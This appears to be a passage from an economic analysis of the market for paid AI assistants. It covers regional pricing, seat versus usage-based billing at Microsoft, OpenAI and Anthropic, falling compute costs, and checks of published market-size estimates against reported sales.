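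The best predictor of how strongly exposure translated into use was the share of a country's workers who spend all or almost all of their working time at a computer. The correlation was 0.88, so this share accounts for roughly three quarters of the variation between countries. Among countries with similar computer use, the link between exposure and use was stronger where more workers received training (a correlation of 0.49) and where the average job involved more problem-solving and other abstract work (0.41), but it was almost unrelated to economic output per worker (0.04). With only 35 countries, these correlations can't establish causes.

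Income could still matter to sellers, because it probably affects whether workers pay for an AI assistant more than whether they use one. The survey question covered only use, and the free version of ChatGPT costs a worker in Portugal no more than one in Luxembourg.

Researchers disagree about why workers in Europe use AI less than those in the United States. As Henseke describes it, Bick and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in demographics, the mix of firms and, above all, how much employers encourage AI use. Henseke puts more weight on workers themselves. In his data, exposure to AI was more likely to lead to use among people who had degrees, did abstract work or had a say in workplace decisions, while workplace size made no clear difference once he accounted for the other factors. If Bick and colleagues are right, European use could rise quickly when employers buy seats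 and promote them. Henseke's explanation implies that many of those seats might go unused until workers have the skills and freedom to use them, and that personal subscriptions may spread first.

Neither study covers Asia, Africa or Latin America in much depth. Usage records from individual AI companies cover more countries, but they are a poor substitute for a survey of workers. A single company's records leave out people who use rival products, and the company often can't tell whether a user is at work.

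### China

China needs separate treatment because most of its office workers are outside the market for American assistants. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and it warns in *ChatGPT Supported Countries* that using the service from an unlisted country can get an account blocked or suspended. Some people get around such limits, but an employer is unlikely to buy thousands of seats that the seller could switch off.

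Chinese workers can also use capable domestic assistants for free, so local sellers of paid plans compete with free versions, as OpenAI does elsewhere.

Employers in China and elsewhere have another alternative to buying a licence for each worker. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights of their models, the files needed to run them. Sacra's *Anthropic* explains that customers can adapt these models and run them through independent providers. An employer that builds an assistant this way pays for computing and for the engineers who maintain it. Its spending would appear in a cloud company's accounts, not as subscription revenue.

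There is no reliable data on how many Chinese office workers have a paid plan or what they pay. Low spending on subscriptions wouldn't necessarily mean low use. For an American seller, the safest assumption is that China adds nothing. An estimate for all sellers has to include China, but any price it uses is a guess.

### How much revenue comes from outside the United States

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, and less than 20% came from subscriptions, according to the filings for its share sale, as reported in Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) puts the year's total revenue at nearly $4.6 billion, so about $1.5 billion came from abroad and less than $920 million came from subscriptions worldwide.

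Combining the two percentages is unsafe because these figures don't show that subscriptions have the same regional split as the rest of the business. If a third of subscription revenue also came from abroad, it would be about $300 million at most. About 47% of sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, and a few large customers can shift the total, since two of them accounted for nearly a quarter of revenue. The foreign third also combines rich countries with poor ones, so it is of little use for estimating demand in India or Nigeria.

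Anthropic's subscription revenue has since grown much larger. Sacra estimates it at $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 21% of the company's revenue. If the foreign share were the same as last year, $2.3 billion of that would come from abroad, but the share may have changed as the company grew.

Americans provide two thirds of the revenue at Anthropic, but almost certainly a smaller share of the revenue from ChatGPT's personal subscriptions. In early 2026, they held roughly 11 million of ChatGPT's 50 million personal subscriptions. If they paid an average of $20 a month, their share of revenue would reach two thirds only if the other 39 million subscribers averaged $2.80, well below the full price of ChatGPT Go in India. If subscribers abroad averaged a more plausible $10, the American share would be about 36%.

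### Weighting workers by regional price

The estimated addressable market is considerably smaller when each region has its own price. Under the middle definition, about 230 million white-collar workers are in high-income countries and about 385 million are elsewhere. The table divides those 385 million into three groups. Both the division and the prices are assumptions.

The assumed price is $5 in India and other lower-income countries, close to the local price of Go. In middle-income countries outside China it is $10, the average if a third of subscribers have a $20 plan and the rest have a $5 plan. The assumed price in China is also $5, for lack of a better estimate.

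| Group | White-collar workers | Assumed monthly price | Yearly market at $20 | Yearly market at the regional price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 230 million | $20 | $55.2 billion | $55.2 billion |
| Middle-income countries outside China | 125 million | $10 | $30.0 billion | $15.0 billion |
| India and other lower-income countries | 130 million | $5 | $31.2 billion | $7.8 billion |
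| China | 130 million | $5 | $31.2 billion | $7.8 billion |
| World | 615 million | $11.60 on average | $147.6 billion | $85.8 billion |

Using the American price everywhere overstates the market by 72%. Without China, the regional total is $78 billion. High-income countries have 37% of the workers but 64% of the spending, so the total depends mostly on them. If a third of buyers in those countries chose the $8 Go plan instead of a $20 plan, the world total would fall by $11 billion, which is more than the total for India and lower-income countries. Counting another 50 million white-collar workers in lower-income countries would add only $3 billion.

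Using the American price for every country causes a smaller error when estimating revenue from people who already pay. Suppose that 60 million of the roughly 80 million white-collar workers with a paid plan live in high-income countries, 14 million in middle-income countries, 6 million in lower-income countries, and none in China. With one plan each at the regional prices, they would bring in $16.4 billion a year, compared with $19.2 billion if everyone paid $20 a month. The American price would overstate revenue by only 17%, because most of these subscribers live where prices are high.

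That will change if growth comes mainly from poorer countries. If another 80 million people subscribed, 60 million of them in lower-income countries and 20 million in rich ones, the number of paying users would double, but revenue would rise by only about half, or $8.4 billion.

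## Charging for use as well as for seats

A subscriber pays the same monthly fee whether she asks ten questions or keeps an agent busy all day, but the agent costs the seller far more in computing. Sellers have therefore begun to add usage-based charges. Employers already pay a lot in these charges for programmers' work, but much less for other office work.

### Why a flat fee suits agents badly

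In a chat, the user has to read each answer and type the next question, which limits how much computing one person can use. An agent can work for hours from a single instruction, and one person can run several at once. The seller pays for computing at every step.

Suppose a seller has 100 subscribers who each pay $20 a month. Ninety-five of them each ask 200 questions a month, and each question costs the seller one cent. The other five each give an agent 150 long tasks a month, and each task costs the seller $3.

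| | 95 light users | 5 heavy users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | $1,900 | $100 | $2,000 |
| Computing costs | $190 | $2,250 | $2,440 |
| Profit or loss | $1,710 | –$2,150 | –$440 |

The seller could try to break even by raising everyone's price to $24.40. But if 20 light users then cancelled, the remaining 80 subscribers would pay $1,952 and cost $2,400 to serve, so the seller would lose about as much as before. A higher price tends to drive away the lightest users, who are the profitable ones.

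Charging for extra usage avoids this problem. If the $20 fee includes $10 worth of computing and the seller bills the rest at cost, each heavy user pays $460 and the seller makes $1,760. Some of the five heavy users would probably run fewer tasks at that price, but this wouldn't reduce the seller's profit, because it earns nothing on the extra tasks. Usage limits also solve part of the problem.

Actual spending per user also varies widely. GeekPark's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of Anthropic's share-sale filing, compares two groups of Claude Enterprise users in the third quarter of 2026. Those who didn't use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent an average of less than $75 a month. The top 5% of Claude Code users spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500. A company with 95 people spending $75 a month and five spending $1,500 would pay $7,125 for the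 95 and $7,500 for the five.

The $75 figure is more relevant to most white-collar workers. If the average includes the $20 seat fee, up to $55 is for usage. An ordinary office worker at one of these companies may therefore bring in more than three times the price of her seat. But "less than $75" could mean $40, and companies that choose Claude Enterprise are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most.

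### Microsoft's move to seats plus consumption

Microsoft introduced usage-based billing for GitHub Copilot in the spring of 2026. In July it did the same for Cowork, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that carries out multi-step office tasks. Microsoft said thousands of customers were paying for Cowork by the end of that month.

The next step affects smaller firms. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business* that the seat covers "everyday" tasks, while complex, long-running agent tasks use Copilot Credits, which Microsoft bills separately. The change applies to new Copilot Business seats that firms buy through Microsoft's partners, the companies that resell and manage its software.

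Microsoft first planned to switch on usage billing by default for these seats on 2 November, then moved the date to 1 December. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback* that in early November the company postponed the change again, to between January and March 2027. Two delays in one autumn suggest that partners and their customers were not ready for variable bills.

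The default limit will be 4,000 credits per user per month. *Copilot Spending Policies* (Heil, 2026) values these credits at about $40 and calculates that a firm with 100 users could owe up to $4,000 a month for them. The firm's seats cost $2,100 a month, so its total bill would almost triple if every employee reached the limit. If one in ten did and the others used no credits, monthly revenue per user would rise only from $21 to $25.

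Partners can set a customer's limit to zero, but Cowork and some other products require usage billing. A firm that wants a fixed bill must therefore give up some of the features that make agents useful.

### Who pays for the credits

In Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Satya Nadella distinguishes between two budgets. The IT department typically pays for subscriptions, which give everyone in the organisation the same basic assistant. Individual business units pay for consumption, and their spending depends on what the agents' work is worth to them.

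For example, an insurer's IT director might buy 1,000 seats at $30 and have no budget left. The claims department might pay a contractor $10,000 a month to sort incoming documents. If an agent can do that job for $2,000 in credits, the head of claims can buy them with money that used to go to the contractor. The seller earns an extra $2,000 without selling another seat or persuading the IT director to spend more.

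The insurer would need the same credits whether it had 500 employees or 5,000, as long as the number of claims stayed the same.

Nadella has an interest in telling investors that a second budget exists. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, was more cautious and expected customers to adopt consumption pricing more slowly than they had for coding, according to Millward. A programmer's agent can test whether its code works, but it is harder for an insurer to check whether an agent sorted 10,000 documents correctly. That may make the head of claims slower to approve a bill with no fixed limit.

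### Usage and subscriptions at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both released new top models with higher API prices in April 2026. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison explains that both companies also now charge enterprise customers API prices, after previously giving them extreme discounts. For example, a firm that used $10,000 worth of computing a month at a 60% discount would now pay $10,000 instead of $4,000 for the same work.

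Willison thinks the companies can do this because agents such as Claude Code, Anthropic's Cowork (not Microsoft's product of the same name) and OpenAI's Codex are valuable enough for businesses to pay the full price. He calls charging $10 to $20 a month per user only "an OK business".

Anthropic's filing divides its revenue into usage and subscriptions. GeekPark gives the figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026. The third-quarter split is an estimate that combines the quarter's $17 billion total with Sacra's estimate of $6.9 billion in subscription revenue over nine months.

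| Period | Usage | Subscriptions | Subscriptions as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.8 billion | $0.8 billion | 17% |
| First half of 2026 | $13.1 billion | $3.2 billion | 20% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about $13.3 billion | about $3.7 billion | about 22% |

Usage charges bring in about four fifths of revenue, but subscription revenue has been growing slightly faster. If Sacra's estimate is right, Anthropic earned more from subscriptions in the third quarter than in the first half of the year.

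The usage column is a poor guide to spending on assistants because it includes spending by companies that build Claude into their own products. About 48% of Anthropic's first-half sales came through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and much of that was probably for software development. The subscription column covers Team and Enterprise plans as well as Pro and Max, so individuals account for less than a fifth of revenue.

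Usage revenue from existing customers can grow quickly. Anthropic reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means a group of customers who spent $100 a year ago now spends about $900. The company leaves Pro and Max subscribers out of this measure because they pay fixed prices. Someone on a $20 plan would have to move to a $200 plan to show similar growth.

Revenue from usage can also shrink quickly. Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers use less or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June the company had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, less than two months of sales at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic has been offering businesses lower token prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. These customers again pay a fixed amount, but for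 a quantity of computing rather than a number of people.

Run rates need to be read with extra care when so much revenue comes from usage. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue, according to the Reuters Breakingviews columnist Karen Kwok, quoted in Willison (2026). With $4 billion in usage sales over 28 days and $1 billion in monthly subscriptions, the run rate would be $64 billion. If customers then cut their usage by a quarter, it would fall to $51 billion within four weeks, even if nobody cancelled a subscription.

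### Agents that do more work

Revenue per worker will rise if people hand longer tasks to agents and their employers pay for that use. Microsoft reported in October that automated tasks in Copilot had nearly doubled since July. Over the quarter, the number of Copilot customers using credits through usage-based billing grew by more than 75%. In July it had reported that credit use in its customer service software increased fourfold in a quarter, although much of that work may involve answering customers rather than helping office staff.

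These growth rates don't show how much money is involved, because Microsoft hasn't published the number of credits or their total price. At list price, 30 million Copilot seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year. If one user in ten also spent $40 a month on credits, that would add $1.4 billion, or 13%. If every user did, it would add $14.4 billion and more than double the total.

The lower figure seems closer to how people worked in 2026. In Epoch AI's March poll, only 6% of American AI users had relied on AI heavily throughout a day in the past week. Agents have improved since then, but most office workers would still have to change their habits a great deal before a $40 limit affected them.

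Some employers are already worried about their AI bills. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls corporate concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". The article also cites the consultancy Bain, which surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that the value they expected from AI "didn't arrive". An employer that doubts the value of its usage can cut that usage the next month, but it may have already paid for its seats until the end of the year.

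### Falling costs

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of the computing needed to perform a task at a given level has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year. The estimate comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, so the rate for office work could differ.

At that rate, a year later the heavy user whose 150 tasks cost $450 a month would cost the seller about $35 a month. All 100 subscribers together would cost less than $200, and the flat $20 fee would be very profitable again. This assumes they kept doing the same tasks, but many would probably move on to harder ones or run more agents, as they could now afford to.

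Customers' bills have fallen much more slowly than Epoch AI's figure might suggest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that contractual discounts and price cuts on new models reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the reductions offset only a tenth of the roughly $6 billion in growth there would otherwise have been.

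The difference arises partly because Epoch AI holds performance constant, while customers keep switching to better models. A firm could save a lot by staying with last year's model, but many firms pay more for the newest one. Some new models do cost less per task, however. According to Rijo, Anthropic's filing puts the cost of a task with Claude Opus 5.5 about 40% below its cost with Opus 5. A customer would have to run about 67% more tasks to spend as much as before.

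Computing capacity is also scarce. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter, largely because it had to buy expensive capacity at short notice. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models. That wouldn't be enough to give each of the world's 560 to 670 million white-collar workers an agent that runs continuously. But the same chips could run billions of agents on efficient open models.

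Seat prices have barely fallen with costs. A typical plan cost $20 at the beginning of 2025 and costs $20 now. If Epoch AI's rate held, the cost of a given level of performance fell more than eightyfold over those seven quarters. Sellers passed on most of the improvement to customers as better models and new features. They could do the same in future, which would keep revenue per seat steady while the product improved.

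Usage-based charges are more exposed, because customers can choose a cheaper model for each task. Copilot now sends 90% of queries through a system that picks a model according to quality, speed and cost. Microsoft also introduced a way to combine several models for programming, which it says can cut costs by up to 77%. Nadella expects some work to move onto people's own computers. He said the latest PCs can run last year's leading models, which would make some AI use "effectively unmetered". An accountant could then summarise invoices on her laptop without spending credits.

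### Fewer office jobs, fewer seats

If AI lets an employer do the same work with fewer people, the employer will need fewer seats. Whether the seller loses money depends on what the employer does with the wages it saves.

A firm with 100 clerks might pay $30 a month for each clerk's seat. At $50 an hour, each clerk costs the firm about $8,700 a month. If an agent lets the firm cut ten jobs, the seller loses $300 a month in seat revenue, while the firm saves about $87,000. The seller's total revenue still rises if the firm spends at least 0.4% of that saving on the agent.

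So even large job losses could increase spending on AI, but the money may not go to the company that sold the seats. The firm might run an open model on its own servers or buy a finished claims-processing service from another software company. Competition could also push the price of the agents' work down towards its computing cost. If the firm paid $2,500 a month for agents and the price fell thirteenfold over the next year, it would then pay less than $200 a month, and the seller would earn less than it did from the ten seats.

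The market for seats shows little sign yet of shrinking. Growth in paid Microsoft 365 seats slowed only from 6% in the year to June to 5% in the year to September, and Microsoft blamed some of the slowdown on weak sales work. The total includes new frontline seats, however, so office seats could be falling at some large companies. Microsoft's own workforce shrank by 2% in the year to June. A customer with 1,000 seats whose workforce shrank at that rate would need about 20 fewer each year.

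At present, the number of workers without a paid plan matters far more than job losses. American office support jobs fell by 12.5% over ten years, but the number of Copilot seats doubled in six months. If about one white-collar worker in seven has a paid plan, a seller can lose a tenth of its potential users and still have many people left to sign up. Job losses would become a bigger problem once most of the remaining workers had seats.

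### Is per-seat pricing ending?

Some people in the industry expect per-seat pricing to disappear. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Rolfes predicts "the removal of the subscription service" as customers give Claude more work. Chris Miller, chief revenue officer of the Microsoft partner ATB Technologies, told Millward he could imagine licences disappearing one day and the whole market moving to per-token pricing.

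The table compares recent figures for seats and consumption.

| Product | Seats or subscriptions | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | More than 30 million seats in July, twice as many as in January; customers with over 50,000 seats up more than eightfold in a year | Customers using credits up more than 75% in a quarter |
| GitHub Copilot | Business and Enterprise seats still growing after usage billing began | Credit use by agent features more than doubled after usage billing began |
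| Claude | $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $0.8 billion in all of 2025 | $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.8 billion in all of 2025 |

Both kinds of revenue are growing fast, so customers aren't simply swapping seats for usage. The 75% increase is hard to compare with seat growth because it counts customers, and a firm that spends $5 on credits counts as much as one that spends $50,000. If 10,000 firms each spent $2,000 a month, Microsoft would earn $240 million a year from them, about 2% of what its Copilot seats would bring in at list price.

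Microsoft's explanation of its own revenue is better evidence. Hood said that premium seats, including Copilot and the E5 and E7 bundles, led growth in Microsoft 365's revenue per user, and that usage-based products, "primarily GitHub Copilot", also contributed. So outside programming, seats still bring in most of the extra revenue. Large employers also keep ordering them. Volkswagen, for example, announced in October that it would give Copilot to more than 330,000 employees.

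Sellers have a strong reason to keep charging for seats because many customers would pay less without them. Miller warned that as many as 80% of a client's users could be wasting their licences. Suppose a firm pays $2,100 a month for 100 Copilot Business seats and only 20 people use them. If it could pay for usage alone and those 20 each used $40 worth a month, its bill would fall to $800. Each of them would have to use $105 worth for the seller to earn as much as it does from the seats.

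A seller that charged only for usage would therefore earn more from its heaviest customers and lose much of what it gets from idle and lightly used seats. Charging for both seats and usage lets it keep the seat revenue and recover the cost of long tasks. Employers get a predictable price for most of their staff, and the variable part of the bill comes from a smaller group whose work they can check. Usage-only pricing makes more sense for agents that have no particular user to assign a seat to, such as one that sorts an insurer's claims overnight.

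### The $20,000 agent

In early 2025, reports about OpenAI's plans suggested far higher prices for agents. Harvard D3's *AI Agents*, an article from March 2025, lists three monthly prices and the intended use for each. The table compares these prices with what sellers offered or customers paid by late 2026.

| Price reported in 2025 | Intended use | Closest comparison in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
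| $2,000 a month | "High-income knowledge workers" | OpenAI's top personal plan at $500; Claude Enterprise users without Claude Code at less than $75 on average |
| $10,000 a month | Software development | Heaviest 5% of Claude Enterprise users with Claude Code at up to about $1,500; top 1% of firms on Ramp at $10,200 per employee |
| $20,000 a month | PhD-level research | No personal plan from OpenAI above $500 |

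Office workers got agents at a small fraction of the expected price. OpenAI includes its Dots agent in the $20 Plus plan, and Anthropic has begun merging its Cowork agent into the ordinary Claude application. A lawyer or financial analyst who wants an agent to prepare a report can start with the same plan as everyone else and pay more only when she reaches its limits.

The figure of $10,000 a month turned out to be more realistic for programming, but as a usage bill instead of a subscription. A few companies on Ramp spend more than that per developer. They pay for the computing their agents use, so no seller has to persuade an ordinary firm to commit to that much in advance.

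Falling costs are one likely reason that the higher prices never became standard. At Epoch AI's rate, work that cost $2,000 in March 2025 would cost about $24 seven quarters later, and work that cost $20,000 would cost about $235. This comparison is rough, because the reported prices included whatever profit OpenAI hoped to make and nobody outside the company knew how well the agents would work. But a seller still charging $2,000 for the 2025 product would now have to compete with agents in $20 plans.

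## Published market-size estimates, tested against the evidence

Published estimates of the market for AI at work range from $572 million to more than $30 trillion a year, mostly because they measure different things. Some are total wages, some are the number of users multiplied by a price, and some are the combined sales of selected companies. A few are the amount AI would have to earn to repay its investors.

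### Counting wages

In August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its addressable market was worth more than $30 trillion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’ is worth $30 trillion*, writes that the company reportedly started from all the work AI models could do, not from what customers spend on software or subscriptions.

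The figure comes from a press report about a planned pitch. The report appeared two months before Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*, the Journal itself calls such estimates "especially squishy" when they depend on how quickly AI changes whole industries.

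Mayfield had used the same $30 trillion in April 2025, as the cost of the world's white-collar workforce. It expected "AI teammates" to take 20% of roles by 2030:

> $30 trillion in white-collar pay × 20% of roles = $6 trillion a year

Anthropic's figure of $30 trillion is believable as a wage bill. It works out to about $49,000 each for 615 million white-collar workers, the midpoint of the middle definition. That average looks high because most of these workers live outside rich countries, but including teachers and health workers lowers it to between $34,000 and $41,000. The total is also a quarter of world GDP, which Nolan puts at $120 trillion, and white-collar workers could plausibly earn that share. Fred Hickey, who edits an investment newsletter, called the figure absurd because the GDP of the United States is only $32.5 trillion, but world GDP is the better comparison because most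 of the workers live elsewhere.

A worker's pay is a ceiling on what her employer would spend to replace her, so it is a mistake to treat the wage bill as future sales. If a clerk costs her employer $8,700 a month and an agent could do her whole job for the same amount, the employer would gain nothing by switching. It will want to pay much less, and competition between sellers will probably let it. The actual price could be anywhere below $8,700.

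Even if AI took a fifth of roles, sellers would collect only part of the $6 trillion. They would get $600 billion to $900 billion if they captured the 10% to 15% of value that Tunguz considers normal for software, or $180 billion if they captured the 3% that Nordhaus estimated for earlier technologies.

The 20% is also only Mayfield's prediction for 2030, and it is hard to reconcile with the firm's other prediction, that AI will increase the number of jobs. If employers keep paying their staff, they can't spend the same money on AI. The $6 trillion would have to come from the extra goods and services that people and AI produce together, which the calculation doesn't measure.

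### When wages are the right comparison

There is a reasonable case for estimating the market from wages if AI does whole jobs. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the investment firm Backed VC, told Nolan that Claude arguably replaces a programmer's work from start to finish, so its market is the labour market for that work. An employer that no longer has to pay people for that work can spend far more on AI than its software budget would allow.

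Software budgets are smaller than wage bills, though estimates of them vary too. Mayfield puts spending on business software at $660 billion a year. Ben Bajarin, an analyst quoted in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026), puts it at almost $1.5 trillion outside China.

Some firms already spend more than this kind of budget on AI for programming. Among the top 1% of Ramp's customers, AI spending per employee is up to two thirds of a typical engineer's salary.

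But almost all of that money pays for usage. If an agent replaces a clerk completely, the employer no longer needs a seat for her. A wage-based estimate may therefore be useful for judging how much employers could spend on agents, but of little use for estimating the subscription market.

Most large companies spend far less on AI than they do on wages. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each pay Anthropic $100,000 a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic's bills came to less than 0.1% of these customers' total expenses, so their spending could grow tenfold and still be less than 1%. Bajarin took this as a sign that "we are so early", but the percentage would be the same if these companies had already bought most of what they wanted.

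Brunicki expects professional investors to treat the $30 trillion as a kind of mission statement and to look more closely at Anthropic's reported goal of nearly $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade. That goal is less than 1% of the supposed market, but it is still far too much to earn from ordinary subscriptions alone. It would take about 833 million plans at $20 a month, more than one for every white-collar worker in the world. If subscriptions stayed at 21% of revenue, Sacra's figure for the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic would need about 175 million such plans.

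### Counting users

OpenAI's reported projection for 2030 is much closer to an ordinary sales forecast. It is based on 2.6 billion weekly users, of whom 8.5% would subscribe, according to Allwork.Space's *ChatGPT’s Paid Users Could Hit 220 Million By 2030* (2025), which repeats figures first reported by The Information. That makes about 220 million subscribers, who would pay $53 billion a year if each had a $20-a-month plan.

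The paid share was the ambitious part of this projection when it appeared in November 2025, since only about 5% of weekly users had been paying that July. By December 2026 the share was 8.3%, apparently almost the level projected for 2030.

However, the 5% covered only ChatGPT Plus and Pro, while the 8.3% also includes the cheaper Go plan and business seats. Excluding the roughly 15 million business seats assumed earlier leaves personal subscribers at about 7% of weekly users. If the projection covers only personal plans, OpenAI still has to raise that share by about a fifth to meet it.

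It also needs 1.4 billion more weekly users. ChatGPT gained about 500 million in the 16 months to December 2026, and at that pace it would reach 2.6 billion around September 2030. That pace may be hard to keep up, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China and many of the remaining potential users live where $20 is a large part of a month's pay.

The weakest input in the $53 billion estimate is therefore the price, which isn't part of the reported projection. If half of the subscribers had Plus and half had Go at its American price, the average would be $14 a month and the total $37 billion a year. If white-collar workers made up the same share of these subscribers as in the earlier estimate for today's personal subscribers, they would account for about 116 million of the 220 million. At $14 a month, they would pay just under $20 billion a year.

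### A forecast from 2024

Enough time has passed to test one older estimate. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extrapolated from recent growth and suggested that a large technology company might start earning $100 billion a year from AI in the middle of 2026. He gave the example of a third of Microsoft Office's roughly 350 million paid subscribers buying an AI add-on for $100 a month, which would be about 117 million people paying a total of $140 billion a year.

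| | Aschenbrenner's example | Microsoft 365 Copilot, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Office subscribers | 350 million | 470 million |
| Share with the add-on | 33% | 6.4% |
| Monthly price | $100 | $30 at list price |
| Yearly revenue | $140 billion | $10.8 billion at list price |

Microsoft had more Office customers than he assumed, but the share who bought the add-on was about a fifth of what he assumed, and the price was less than a third of his. The resulting revenue, before discounts, was 8% of his figure.

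He justified the price by pointing out that $100 is worth only a few hours of a worker's time. This reasoning mostly holds up. At HMRC's estimate of 12 minutes saved a day, an American office worker would save time worth $210 a month, so a $100 add-on would pay for itself if she used about half of that time well. But the example left out competition. An employer has no reason to pay $100 for a good assistant when several companies sell one for $20 to $30.

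His date for the $100 billion was closer. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) puts the combined annual recurring revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion in July 2026. No single company had reached that figure, but AI revenue as a whole had grown about as fast as he expected. His example, in which office workers bought an add-on, was wrong about both the customers and the form of payment, because much of the money came from programmers' use of Claude Code.

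### What market-research firms count

Market-research firms sell reports that estimate the size of a product category, usually with a growth rate for the next five or ten years. Two of these reports cover AI assistants and give completely different figures.

MarketsandMarkets' *AI Assistant Market* gives a market size of $7.11 billion for 2026 and $26.75 billion for 2031, growing by 30.4% a year. MarketPublishers' *Global AI Work Assistants Market Research Report 2026* (2026), a listing for a study by the firm Bosson, gives $572 million for 2025 and growth of 5.3% a year. MarketsandMarkets' figure for 2025 is $5.02 billion, almost nine times as large.

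The product descriptions don't explain the difference. Bosson defines a work assistant as software that understands a user's instructions and helps with tasks such as schedules, documents, emails and meetings. Microsoft 365 Copilot fits this definition. But the 12 companies Bosson profiles are mostly makers of specialised tools, including Grammarly for writing, Otter for meeting notes and Fyle for expenses. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic aren't among them.

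MarketsandMarkets does include those four. It also covers eight kinds of assistant, from meeting tools to software for programmers, and counts sales to individuals as well as employers. Most of the gap between the two reports seems to come from Bosson leaving out the largest sellers.

Reported sales suggest that both totals are far too low.

| Published estimate | Reported sales to compare it with |
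|---|---|
| MarketPublishers: $572 million for all work assistants in 2025 | Anthropic's subscriptions alone brought in about $800 million in 2025 |
| MarketsandMarkets: $5.02 billion for all AI assistants in 2025 | 35 million ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers in July 2025 would pay at least $8.4 billion a year at list price |
| MarketsandMarkets: $7.11 billion for all AI assistants in 2026 | Anthropic's subscriptions alone brought in $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 |

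MarketsandMarkets defines the market more broadly than this report does, so a narrow definition can't explain its low figure. It attributes 69.3% of the 2026 total to enterprises, which leaves about $2.2 billion for individuals. ChatGPT's 85 million personal subscribers would pay almost four times that even if they all had the Go plan at its American price.

The forecast starts from a figure that is several times too low, so even with a 30% growth rate, it reaches a 2031 total that sellers may already have passed. Gartner's forecast of $14.2 billion for consumer AI revenue in 2025, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, was nearly three times MarketsandMarkets' total for consumers and businesses together. Anyone using one of these reports should add up the known sales of the companies it lists before relying on its total.

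### What AI would have to earn

Other figures start from costs. JPMorgan estimated in November 2025 that AI would have to bring in about $650 billion a year, indefinitely, to give investors a 10% return on what they were expected to spend through 2030. The bank expressed this as about $35 a month from every iPhone user or $180 a month from every Netflix subscriber.

The consultancy Bain's *Global Technology Report 2025* put the revenue needed to sustain data-centre investment higher, at $2 trillion a year by 2030. It expected companies to need about $500 billion of new data-centre investment a year by then, and cloud companies can usually sustain that level of investment only with revenue about four times as large. Bain calculated that revenue would fall $800 billion short even if businesses spent all their likely savings from AI on more AI.

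The next table divides each requirement among white-collar workers.

| If this group paid for everything | Number of people | JPMorgan: $650 billion | Bain: $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All white-collar workers | 615 million | $88 a month each | $271 a month each |
| White-collar workers in high-income countries | 230 million | $236 a month each | $725 a month each |
| White-collar workers who already have a paid plan | about 80 million | $677 a month each | $2,083 a month each |

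Subscriptions at $20 or $30 can't meet either requirement alone. They don't have to, because both requirements cover all AI revenue, including advertising, usage by software companies and products not yet launched.

Neither calculation is evidence that customers will pay, because needing more revenue doesn't create demand. If AI revenue turns out to be $300 billion, investors will earn less than they hoped or lose money. The revenue required can also fall if companies cancel data centres or chips become cheaper.

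Companies' heavy investment in data centres is some evidence of strong demand, but companies also build them because they fear falling behind rivals. Anthropic's shortage of computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026 also suggests strong demand, but it is weak evidence of what office workers will pay in 2030.

Anthropic's contracts show more concretely how much revenue a single seller needs. According to Sacra, the company has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, of which it expects to incur about $447.5 billion before 2031. That is roughly $105 billion a year before its other costs, or the revenue from 439 million $20-a-month plans. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate was $80 billion at the end of October, already a large part of that yearly amount, but customers can reduce their usage much more easily than Anthropic can leave its contracts.

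Investors can do a similar calculation from a company's share price. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) asks what revenue would justify buying Anthropic at a reported valuation of $2 trillion. If next year's revenue is about $82 billion and then grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best ten years from a similar size, a buyer would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% on US government bonds. If next year's revenue is $193 billion, the return would be 11.4% to 13.9%.

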